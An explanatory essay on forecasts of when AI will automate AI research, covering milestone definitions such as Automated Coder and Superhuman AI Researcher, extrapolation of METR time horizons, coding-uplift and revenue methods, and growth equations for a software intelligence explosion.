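# Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research: how uncertain they are and how to judge their revision

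## What is being forecast, and what a forecast date means

Forecasts of AI research automation estimate when AI systems will be able to do the work of the people who develop AI. Much of the interest in them comes from a possible feedback loop in which AI helps build AI that is better at research, so progress might be much faster once AI can do the research. Forecasters call their estimates "timelines" and the period between automated research and AI far beyond human ability "takeoff".

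Published forecasts for very capable AI range from 2027 to the twenty-second century. This is partly because forecasters disagree, but also because they have different events in mind, or because some give the most likely year while others give the year by which the event is 50% likely to have happened.

### What AI researchers do

A researcher at an AI company has an idea, such as a better training method, writes code to try it on a small model, runs the code on the company's chips and interprets the result. The company tests promising ideas in larger trials and uses the best of them in its next big training run. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divides this work into experiment selection, which covers having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results, and experiment implementation, which covers writing, running and monitoring the code.

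Forecasters expect implementation to be easier to automate than selection, because there is a lot of code to train on and a computer can often check quickly whether a program works. Nobody has a comparable check for whether a research direction was worth six months of work. Selection requires what forecasters call "research taste", the ability to choose good directions and experiments and to learn from the results.

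Automating coding alone speeds up research less than it speeds up coding. If a project takes ten weeks and five of them go on coding, an AI that writes the code instantly still leaves five weeks of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that coding about 100 times faster would speed up algorithmic progress only about fivefold, because people would still have to wait for experiments to run and discuss what to try next. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI tracked these effects inside one company, from the use of coding agents through to experiments and capability scores, and reported that agents speed up the work but perform unevenly.

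### Five milestones

The most detailed set of milestones comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo founded. The first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC). The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says an AC exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the more exact test that the group's forecasting model uses. Working alone, on at most 5% of the company's computing power, the AI must keep the company progressing as fast as its human coders would without any AI.

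A Superhuman Coder (SC), from the group's April 2025 forecasts, is a stronger version of an AC. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) requires that the company could, again using 5% of its computing power, run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. This is equivalent to giving each research engineer 900 copies of the best one, which is far more than an AC requires.

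A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) adds research taste, and so covers all of AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point where a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In April 2025 the definition also required a SAR to be 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous than the humans, but since December 2025 a SAR has only had to match the best of them. Under the newer definition, a SAR must still qualify as an AC but doesn't need the 900-fold output of an SC, so the milestones need not arrive in their usual order.

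The last two milestones concern cognitive work in general rather than AI research. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work. For modelling purposes, the group asks whether the AI could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, where "much better" means that the gap between the AI and the best human is twice the gap between the best human and the median professional.

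Each of these is met only when the AI's weakest relevant skill is good enough. A participant in the online exchange *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* pointed out that an SC has to beat all research engineers at every pure engineering task, including whichever one turns out to be the bottleneck. An AI that excels at nine-tenths of the job does not qualify, which is one reason impressive demonstrations can come years before a milestone is reached.

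A forecast date for one milestone is a poor guide to the date for another. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 for AC and around the end of 2028 for SAR, a gap of more than a year that involved no change of mind. Matching dates can be just as misleading. At the end of 2025 Eli Lifland, another member of the group, had a median of mid-2032 for AC, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gave the same year. But that model does not separate research taste from software engineering, so its date is not specific to either AC or SAR. Wording matters even within a single survey. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations.

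How quickly SAR would lead to ASI is another separate question. After reading new evidence of faster progress in November 2026, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, became much more confident that AI research would be automated early, but only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Only the second claim requires the feedback loop to keep strengthening even with a fixed supply of chips.

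### The quantities forecasters measure

Forecasters cannot directly measure how close any of the milestones is, so they track other things. The best known is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that an AI completes with a stated reliability. In early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning that it succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled human 15 minutes. The figure depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon about 20 times higher on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on the standard task collection of METR, the evaluation group behind the measure.

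Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain in software efficiency, so a company that uses four times the computing power with algorithms three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. In the AI Futures Project's model, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of ECI points. Anthropic has an internal version of the index, AECI.

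Labour uplift is how many times faster people would have to work without AI to match what they produce with it; coding uplift is the same measure for coding alone. Progress speed-up, which is easily confused with labour uplift, is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did before. For example, the AECI score of Anthropic's models used to rise by about 15 points a year and has risen by about 29 a year since October 2025, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That is a progress speed-up of 1.9, whatever its cause. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for progress speed-up, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company meets it when capabilities improve at twice their fastest earlier sustained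 rate and AI is a plausible reason.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues stress that a progress speed-up of 1.7 is much larger than a labour uplift of 1.7. Labour is only one input, so if people get 1.7 times as much done while the supply of chips grows as before, progress speeds up by a factor of less than 1.7. The "AI R&D progress multiplier" in the April 2025 papers is also easy to misread, because it counts only algorithmic progress and leaves out growth in computing power. Nikola Jurkovic, Lifland's co-author on the timelines paper, assumed that algorithms accounted for half of all AI progress in 2024. On that assumption, a multiplier of 5 makes overall progress 3 times as fast, because the other half continues at its old rate.

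### A date is a summary of a distribution

A timeline is a probability distribution over the dates when a milestone might arrive, sometimes with some probability left for "never". A single date, such as October 2028, summarises that distribution and is not a claim that the milestone will arrive exactly then. There are several ways to choose that date.

An invented forecast with round numbers shows the differences. Suppose the time T, in years, from April 2025 until some milestone is lognormal, with a median of 3.5 years and a sigma of 0.8. This means that the natural logarithm of T is normally distributed, with mean ln 3.5 and standard deviation 0.8. Moving one standard deviation from the median multiplies or divides the wait by about 2.2, so there is roughly a two-in-three chance that it lasts between 1.6 and 7.8 years.

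| Summary | Formula | Years from April 2025 | Date | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 3.5 × e^(−1.28 × 0.8) | 1.3 | mid-2026 | 10% |
| Mode | 3.5 × e^(−0.8²) | 1.8 | early 2027 | 21% |
| Median | 3.5 | 3.5 | late 2028 | 50% |
| Mean | 3.5 × e^(0.8²/2) | 4.8 | early 2030 | 66% |
| 90th percentile | 3.5 × e^(1.28 × 0.8) | 9.8 | around the start of 2035 | 90% |

The mode is the most likely date, and the median is the date by which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. Here the median is more than a year and a half later than the mode, though both describe the same belief. The calendar year 2027 gets 19% of the probability, more than 2026 (17%) or 2028 (15%), so someone who holds this view can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while putting an 81% chance on the milestone not arriving that year. The mean is later still because it includes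 a small chance of a very long wait. Forecasters seldom report the mean, with good reason, since any probability of "never", however small, makes it infinite.

Real timelines typically have this lopsided shape because a milestone cannot arrive before today but can be decades late. AI Futures Project gave a more specific reason in reply to a reader: growth in computing power and research staff slows the further out one projects, so each later year brings less progress. The AC forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) show how long the tail can get. Lifland's 10th percentile was June 2027, his median January 2030 and his 90th percentile October 2070. Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was April 2030. Their 10th percentiles were five months apart and their 90th percentiles forty years apart, so they disagreed mostly about what happens if AC does not come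 soon.

It also matters whether a date is a model's output or an all-things-considered forecast, which is a forecaster's final view after adjusting the model's output by judgement. A model can also produce two central dates, one from the median over thousands of simulations with varying parameters and the other from a single run with every parameter at its median. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* notes that the two sometimes differ significantly.

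### AI 2027

The best-known work in this field, *AI 2027* (2025) by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a scenario told in dated instalments, beginning with unreliable AI agents in mid-2025. A fictional company, OpenBrain, reaches SC in March 2027, and in the "race" ending, one of two, ASI follows by December. Lifland said in episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the group knew of no good scenario that tried to play events all the way through. The year in the title is a mode. When the scenario came out in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later: 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2030 for Lifland's SC forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who did much of the writing, suggested that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about one chance in five that events move at least that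 quickly. The mode in the lognormal example falls at almost the same point, 21%. The authors added a note about modes and medians to the website in November 2025, but some newspapers still confused the two afterwards.

Stories of this kind tend to move too fast because of how they are built. For example, a story might have five independent steps in a row, each with a median of one year and the same sigma of 0.8. If every step takes its most likely time, the chain finishes in 2.6 years. The median for the whole chain is about six years, because a step can finish only a few months early but can finish years late.

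### Forecasts with conditions attached

Most of these forecasts are conditional. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe, no serious supply chain disruption, and no slowdown imposed by a government or chosen by the companies. *Takeoff Forecast* assumed that SC would arrive in March 2027 and that training compute would not grow afterwards. Under those assumptions, its median for ASI was April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100. A reader who overlooks the assumptions will mistake this for a prediction that superintelligence will arrive in 2028, although one co-author's own median for SC was 2030.

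For a while, the AI Futures Project was unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Its supplementary material implied that they did, while some of its forecasters assumed there would be no slowdowns. In August 2026 the group settled on forecasting when a milestone would arrive if development went as fast as technically feasible.

To convert a date that assumes no slowdown into an overall forecast, we also need the probability of a slowdown and the probability that SAR arrives by that date if one happens. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down and 10% if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown has a 25% chance. The overall probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%, so SAR is probable without a slowdown but has slightly less than even odds overall. This adjustment matters for published forecasts. In November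 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that SAR would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and called for such a slowdown in the same post.

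## Extending a trend to a threshold

The commonest way to date a milestone such as AC is to extend a trend until it reaches a threshold. A forecaster measures something that grows as AI improves, estimates how long it takes to double, chooses the level that would count as automation, and works out when the trend gets there. With a constant doubling time, the last step is one line:

waiting time = doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ present level)

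Suppose that in April 2026 the best model has an 80% time horizon of 3 hours, and that AC requires an 80% horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours. The threshold is 667 times the present level, and the base-2 logarithm of 667 is the number of doublings still needed, about 9.4. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will reach the threshold in a little over 37 months, in mid-2029. If it doubles every 5.5 months, it will take about 52 months, until the summer of 2030.

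The date is much more sensitive to the doubling time than to the other two inputs. If the present level is twice as high as the forecaster thought, the date moves one doubling time, or four months, earlier. But each month added to the doubling time delays the date by more than nine months.

AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo changed two of the inputs in April 2026. He cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and he cut the horizon he thought AC required from three work-years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lowering that threshold removes 1.6 doublings, or about 6 months at the faster rate. In the example above, the two changes together shorten the wait by about 23 months, of which about 17 come from the shorter doubling time.

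### How METR measures time horizons

Most forecasts of this kind start from METR's data. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR produces it. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For some tasks it has no reliable human time, so it uses an expert's estimate.

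AI agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a human. For each model, the fit estimates h, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time (its 50% horizon), and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, for instance, the 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes. That tenfold gap equals 3.3 doublings, so a threshold chosen for one reliability level gives a badly wrong date when applied to the other.

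A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of newcomers to the codebase, and an engineer who already knew it would probably need less time.

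*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth appeared faster in later data. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

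In January 2026 METR moved to version 1.1 of its suite, adding longer tasks and removing some flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons on the new version were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, which gives a wait of 34 months in the worked example. The original doubling time of seven months gives 66, so a forecaster has to decide how much past data to fit before the formula is useful.

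### Why long horizons are hard to measure

When announcing version 1.1, METR (2026) acknowledged that the suite still had relatively few tasks that challenged the latest models. In March 2026 it had about 230 tasks, the longest of which took under 30 hours. A threshold of one work-year was therefore nearly 70 times longer than anything METR could test.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks with estimated human times above eight hours at least some of the time. So few failures on the longest tasks make it hard to tell where the model's limit is. METR's central estimate of its time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, the estimate was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55, and METR noted on the chart that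 measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The Mythos interval spans 2.7 doublings, or 11 months of progress at four months per doubling.

In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated how much different problems could distort the 50% horizons of recent models. The last column of the table below converts those estimates into months.

| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon | Shift in the forecast date at 4 months per doubling |
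|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the suite happens to include | often a factor of 2 either way | 4 months either way |
| Choice of curve | up to 35% shorter | up to 2.5 months later |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 40% shorter for Opus 4.6 | 3 months later |
| Errors in the human times | perhaps 30% shorter, possibly 0 to 60% | 2 months later, possibly 0 to 5 |

Most of these corrections lower the 50% horizon, but they can raise the 80% horizon, and some alternative curves double it. Better performance on short tasks can also lower the fitted 50% horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because occasional failures on trivial tasks had been flattening the curve and moving its 50% point to longer tasks.

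The doubling time of METR's trend is known more reliably than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, including the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the worked example, a 10% change in the doubling time shifts the forecast date by nearly four months, and a factor of 2.3 in the horizons shifts it by nearly five. One bias that remains untested is that METR may have used more skilled people on the harder tasks. If so, the long tasks look shorter than they should, and the true growth is faster than estimated.

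A constant doubling time also doesn't necessarily mean constant progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AIs barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth at short horizons may have required little improvement in the models, so I'd expect a forecaster who knows this to give more weight to growth at longer horizons.

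### The newest measurements

METR's latest results came out on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to press coverage that Faisal (2026) summarised in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

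This is evidence against a slowdown that several forecasters had expected. In December 2025 Kokotajlo argued that growth had sped up because companies were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. He expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average once reinforcement learning took up most of the training budget and could no longer be scaled up so fast. *METR Time Horizons* contains a similar argument for a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. By November 2026 the horizon data did not show a slowdown.

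The update also included open-ended tasks, on which the models did much worse. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks call for judgement that a computer can't easily check, as does much of the experiment selection a SAR would have to do.

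### Choosing the threshold

A model has a different horizon on each kind of task, so a forecaster has to say which kind the threshold refers to. One researcher at Redwood Research estimated from his own trials that there is a twentyfold gap between the horizons on METR's suite and on software tasks that are easy to check. That gap equals 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months, and he thought a gap of more than a hundredfold was plausible.

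AI agents can work productively for longer on software because they can write a set of tests and keep revising their work until the tests pass. A bad decision delays the project but doesn't ruin it. In two very large software projects, the researcher found that AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a hard AI research task, where progress depended on having good ideas, they managed between a few days and a little over a week. Most research at AI companies is expensive to check or needs judgement, so the horizon from the software projects is the wrong one for forecasting when AC or SAR will arrive.

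Estimates differ on how much shorter horizons are on companies' real work. Redwood Research guessed that they were two or three times shorter on randomly chosen internal tasks than on METR's suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The two estimates don't flatly contradict each other, because Naam's comparison is partly between extrapolation and measurement and uses a different reliability level from Redwood's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied, which is more damaging to this method. A constant gap shifts the date by a fixed amount, about 20 months for a factor of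 33, but if real work has a longer doubling time, the error grows with every doubling.

Nobody has a good way to choose the threshold. In the April 2025 forecasts by Lifland and Jurkovic, Lifland's median requirement for SC was a ten-year horizon on METR's tasks, and Jurkovic's was six weeks. At their doubling time of 4.5 months, this difference alone moves the forecast date by 28 months. Lifland thought a six-month horizon would be enough on real work, timed against top experts, and that this corresponded to ten years on METR's cleaner tasks. His 80% interval around the ten-year median ran from one month to 1,200 years, a range of almost 14 doublings, which would take more than five years at the same rate.

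High scores are also weak evidence that a threshold is close. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None, not even the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

It is also unclear what counts as a year-long task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a task has to be a unit that people can't trivially split up. Cotra pointed out that longer human projects are easier to split, so a project of many months may be a bundle of tasks that each last a few weeks. If so, AI agents that reliably handle 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size, with some agents planning and others carrying out the pieces. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two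 months. But if it works even for most coding, the right threshold is far below a work-year.

### Exponential and faster-than-exponential growth

So far every doubling has taken the same time, which is what exponential growth means. In superexponential growth each doubling takes less time than the one before. Lifland and Jurkovic modelled this by making each doubling 10% shorter than the last, and also allowed for a subexponential case in which each is 10% longer. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before it, then n doublings take

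D × (1 − r^n) ÷ (1 − r)

months. For the 9.4 doublings in the worked example, the waits are as follows.

| Growth | First doubling takes 4 months | First doubling takes 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 25 months | 35 months |
| Constant doubling time | 37.5 months | 52 months |
| Each doubling 10% longer | 58 months | 79 months |

In the superexponential case, infinitely many doublings take a finite total time, 40 months if the first takes four, so the horizon passes every threshold within that time. The choice of threshold therefore matters less than under constant doubling. Raising it from one work-year to three adds about two months instead of six.

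One theoretical argument for a curve of this kind is that if AI will one day outperform people on tasks of every length, its horizon must eventually become infinite, which an exponential never does. Intuitively, going from one-day projects to two-day projects may also take more new skill than going from one month to two, because someone who can manage a one-month project already has most of the skills a two-month project requires. Redwood Research suggested that AI had already entered this phase on software tasks that take little effort to check, because an AI that can keep noticing and fixing its own mistakes has no obvious limit on how long it can work.

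The data don't show conclusively whether the trend is exponential or superexponential. METR found that an exponential fitted its results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth has since been faster than the original trend of doubling every seven months. Kokotajlo was inclined not to take this as evidence of superexponential growth, because progress on other benchmarks had sped up at the same time, including some where nobody expects superexponential growth, and the expansion of reinforcement learning could explain the whole speed-up.

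The two curves are also hard to tell apart early on. If both start at 3 hours and take four months to double the first time, the constant trend reaches 48 hours after 16 months and the superexponential one after about 14. That gap of about two months is much smaller than the uncertainty in the single measurement of Mythos Preview, which was equivalent to 11 months. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR might have to stop measuring horizons by 2027 because long tasks cost so much to build and test. Forecasters would then be unable to tell which curve progress was following.

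The choice of growth curve can dominate the forecast. In Kokotajlo's December 2025 comparison, published by AI Futures Project, his model reached AC in 2029 with superexponential growth and in 2034 with exponential growth, keeping everything else fixed. When he used the recent doubling time of about four months, exponential growth reached AC in 2030. He wasn't sure everything else should stay fixed, because someone who believes in a different curve will probably also interpret a one-year horizon differently.

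METR's research note on timelines found a still larger effect in the same model. Changing a single parameter, which sets whether successive doublings get easier or harder, could move the AC date from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note, suspected that nobody could determine this parameter's value because time horizon is too poorly defined, and built a simpler model without it. I think this is the most serious weakness of horizon extrapolation, because measuring today's models better would do little to fix it.

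### Coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when AC would arrive. Its preferred method extrapolates the trend in coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to coding speed, so the forecaster extrapolates the excess over 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that it would be 20 at AC, and that the excess doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 would take the excess 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028.

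Uplift has a much better-defined threshold than time horizon does. The group's full model implied an uplift of 32 at AC, while Kokotajlo had guessed 20, but using the higher number adds less than four months to the forecast. The shape of the curve also matters less, because fewer doublings remain in which it could bend.

The hard part is measuring the present level. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 was a compromise between an experiment that found very little uplift and staff surveys at Anthropic that averaged about 4. The threshold would be 33 months away if the true figure were 1.2, but only 13 if it were 4. The method therefore replaces a large uncertainty about the threshold with a smaller but still serious one about the present level. The doubling time is also partly a judgement, since Kokotajlo got about 3.5 months from the surveys and lengthened it to five, partly in deference to colleagues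 who thought growth was slower.

The other method extends a trend in revenue. The group found that the annualised revenue of the leading AI company had grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points, and assumed that this relationship would continue. The forecaster then guesses how much revenue a company would have when it reached AC. If the answer is a hundred times its present revenue, reaching AC would take 30 more ECI points, or two years at the 15 points a year that the group used. METR found that the pace of capability progress at Anthropic had doubled, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times according to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If that doubling applied to ECI generally, the 30 points would take one year.

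Companies report revenue in dollars, and customers pay for what is useful rather than what scores well on a test. But revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company sets aside for customers instead of research. The group expected growth to slow, and used a current rate of fivefold to sevenfold a year although Anthropic had been growing tenfold. A hundredfold increase takes 31 months at sixfold a year, compared with 24 months at tenfold. The threshold is again a guess, because no one knows what a company that had automated its coding would earn. An older version of the method avoided that guess by using a threshold roughly the size of the world economy. In December 2025 AI Futures Project started from AI revenue of about $20 billion, assumed it would grow 4.1-fold a year, and projected that it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. It also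 noted that every earlier fast-growing technology sector had eventually levelled off.

### When the methods agree

Kokotajlo was struck that he got basically the same date for AC from time horizon, uplift and revenue. He said he had guessed the parameters without working out the results in his head, and the agreement made him slightly more confident in the date.

How much more confident a forecaster should be after using three methods instead of one depends on how correlated the methods' errors are. Suppose each method gives a date with a standard error of 12 months. If the errors are independent, the average of the three dates has a standard error of about 7 months. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, it is about 11 months, so the second and third methods add almost nothing.

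Some of the errors are separate. For example, a flaw in the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons wouldn't affect Anthropic's revenue. But all three methods feed into one model, which applies the same assumptions about computing power and research staff to each, and a single strong AI release can raise all three measures at once.

The same person also chose the parameters. Someone who has followed AI closely for years has a sense of how near automated coding is, so a three-year horizon will feel too demanding if it implies a date that seems too late. He can choose a shorter one without doing any arithmetic, and thresholds this loose leave plenty of room to do so. The group recognised the danger and tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, although Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting his.

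A better test would give each method to a different forecaster and have them work independently. The closest available substitute is a comparison of the group's own members. Lifland had the same three methods and mostly the same data as Kokotajlo, but his August 2026 median for AC was more than two years later than Kokotajlo's.

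## How AI that does research changes the forecast

Extending a trend works only while its causes keep growing as they did before. Once AI does a large part of the research, they no longer do, because the speed of progress then depends partly on how capable AI already is.

Better AI takes over more of AI research, which gives a company more research labour. That labour, together with chips for experiments, produces better algorithms. These raise software efficiency, so the same chips can train a more capable AI and run more copies of it, and that AI does still more of the research. Two things work against this loop. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and experiments need chips, which better software alone doesn't supply.

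### The growth equation

Thomas Kwa's research note for METR expresses the loop in an equation that economists use for research in general. Written as a growth rate, it is

growth rate of S = L^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

- S is software efficiency, or how much further a given amount of computing power goes than it did at some starting date.
- L is research labour, counting both people and AI.
- C is computing power, including what experiments use.
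- α and ζ set how much faster progress gets with more labour and more computing power. If α is 0.5, quadrupling the labour doubles the growth rate.
- β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then by the time software is four times as efficient, the same labour and computing power yield only half the growth rate.

While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies hire. Software growth then settles at a steady rate of (α × growth of L + ζ × growth of C) ÷ β, where the growth in inputs just offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. The straight trend lines that forecasters extend therefore depend on years of rapid growth in staff and chips.

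If AI does all the research and the supply of chips stays fixed, software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. L then grows in proportion to S, and the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(α − β). Each doubling of S takes 2^(β − α) times as long as the one before, so doublings get shorter if α is greater than β. With α at 0.5, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last if β is 0.3 and 15% more if β is 0.7. A smaller α is enough to shorten doublings if better software also makes each AI a better researcher, because L then grows faster than S.

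Many models express the same condition through one number, r, which Davidson (2026) describes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* as a measure of how steep the diminishing returns are. In the equation above, r is α ÷ β. If r is above 1, the loop produces a "software intelligence explosion", in which progress accelerates without more chips, and if r is below 1, progress slows.

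Forecasters often estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research inputs, but those inputs included computing power. If labour and computing power had grown at the same rate, the calculation would give (α + ζ) ÷ β. With α and ζ both at 0.5 and β at 0.7, the result is 1.4, which suggests an explosion, while the value for a fixed supply of chips is 0.7. To estimate that second value, a forecaster has to remove computing power's contribution to past growth, and nobody knows exactly how large it was.

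Davidson examines another upward bias. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so part of their measured benefit comes from companies scaling up after discovering them. That scale-up wouldn't happen during a software intelligence explosion. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a year's efficiency gain falls from threefold to 2.5-fold when the new algorithms run at the old scale. He concludes that the effect is probably small if companies measure progress every few months. The correction does seem small, but in his example it lowers r by about a sixth, which is enough to bring an estimate of 1.2 down to the threshold.

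### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

The same equation can also give the labour uplift that would produce an observed speed-up. In November 2026, after METR found that capability progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as a year earlier, Cotra calculated how much AI must be speeding up the researchers if AI was responsible.

If training compute, the other part of effective compute, keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply the whole acceleration, so its growth must more than double. The required factor is

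software speed-up = 1 + (progress speed-up − 1) ÷ s

where s is the share of earlier growth in effective compute that came from software. For a progress speed-up of 2, the answer is 3 if s is one half and 2.5 if s is two thirds. Cotra considered 2.5 to 3 reasonable and used 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

Software progress in turn depends on both labour and experiment compute. Cotra assumed that the two matter about equally, which makes α one half. Labour then has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

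That range applies at the moment the acceleration begins. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster, so holding the new pace takes more and more labour. Suppose software efficiency normally triples each year but has grown 2.5 times as fast for six months. It is then 2.3 times higher than it would otherwise have been. With β at 0.3, researchers need 1.6 times as much labour to overcome the extra difficulty, so the uplift needed rises from 6.25 to about 10. Cotra's estimate was also about 10, though she called it very uncertain. Anthropic staff had informally reported an uplift of about 12.

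Labour uplift measures how fast people work, not how many there are. Cotra doubted that Anthropic could have sped up its research that much by hiring more people, however many it hired.

The result depends most on the exponent α. The table shows the labour uplift required at the start of the acceleration, before ideas get harder to find.

| Value of α | Uplift if software runs 2 times as fast | Uplift if software runs 3 times as fast |
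|---|---|---|
| 0.35, the highest that METR's note allows | 7 | 23 |
| 0.5, Cotra's assumption | 4 | 9 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 7 |

The exponents differ partly because Kwa's applies to extra people working in parallel, who get in each other's way, and Cotra's applies to people working faster.

The value of 0.55 comes from a model by Ryan Greenblatt. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&amp;D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used that model to challenge the assumption that experiment compute stayed on its old trend. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to give them more chips. If Anthropic did so, labour explains less of the acceleration, and Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. In Cotra's version of the equation, tripling both labour and experiment compute relative to their old trends would triple the pace of software progress, so the labour uplift would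 be 3 instead of 9.

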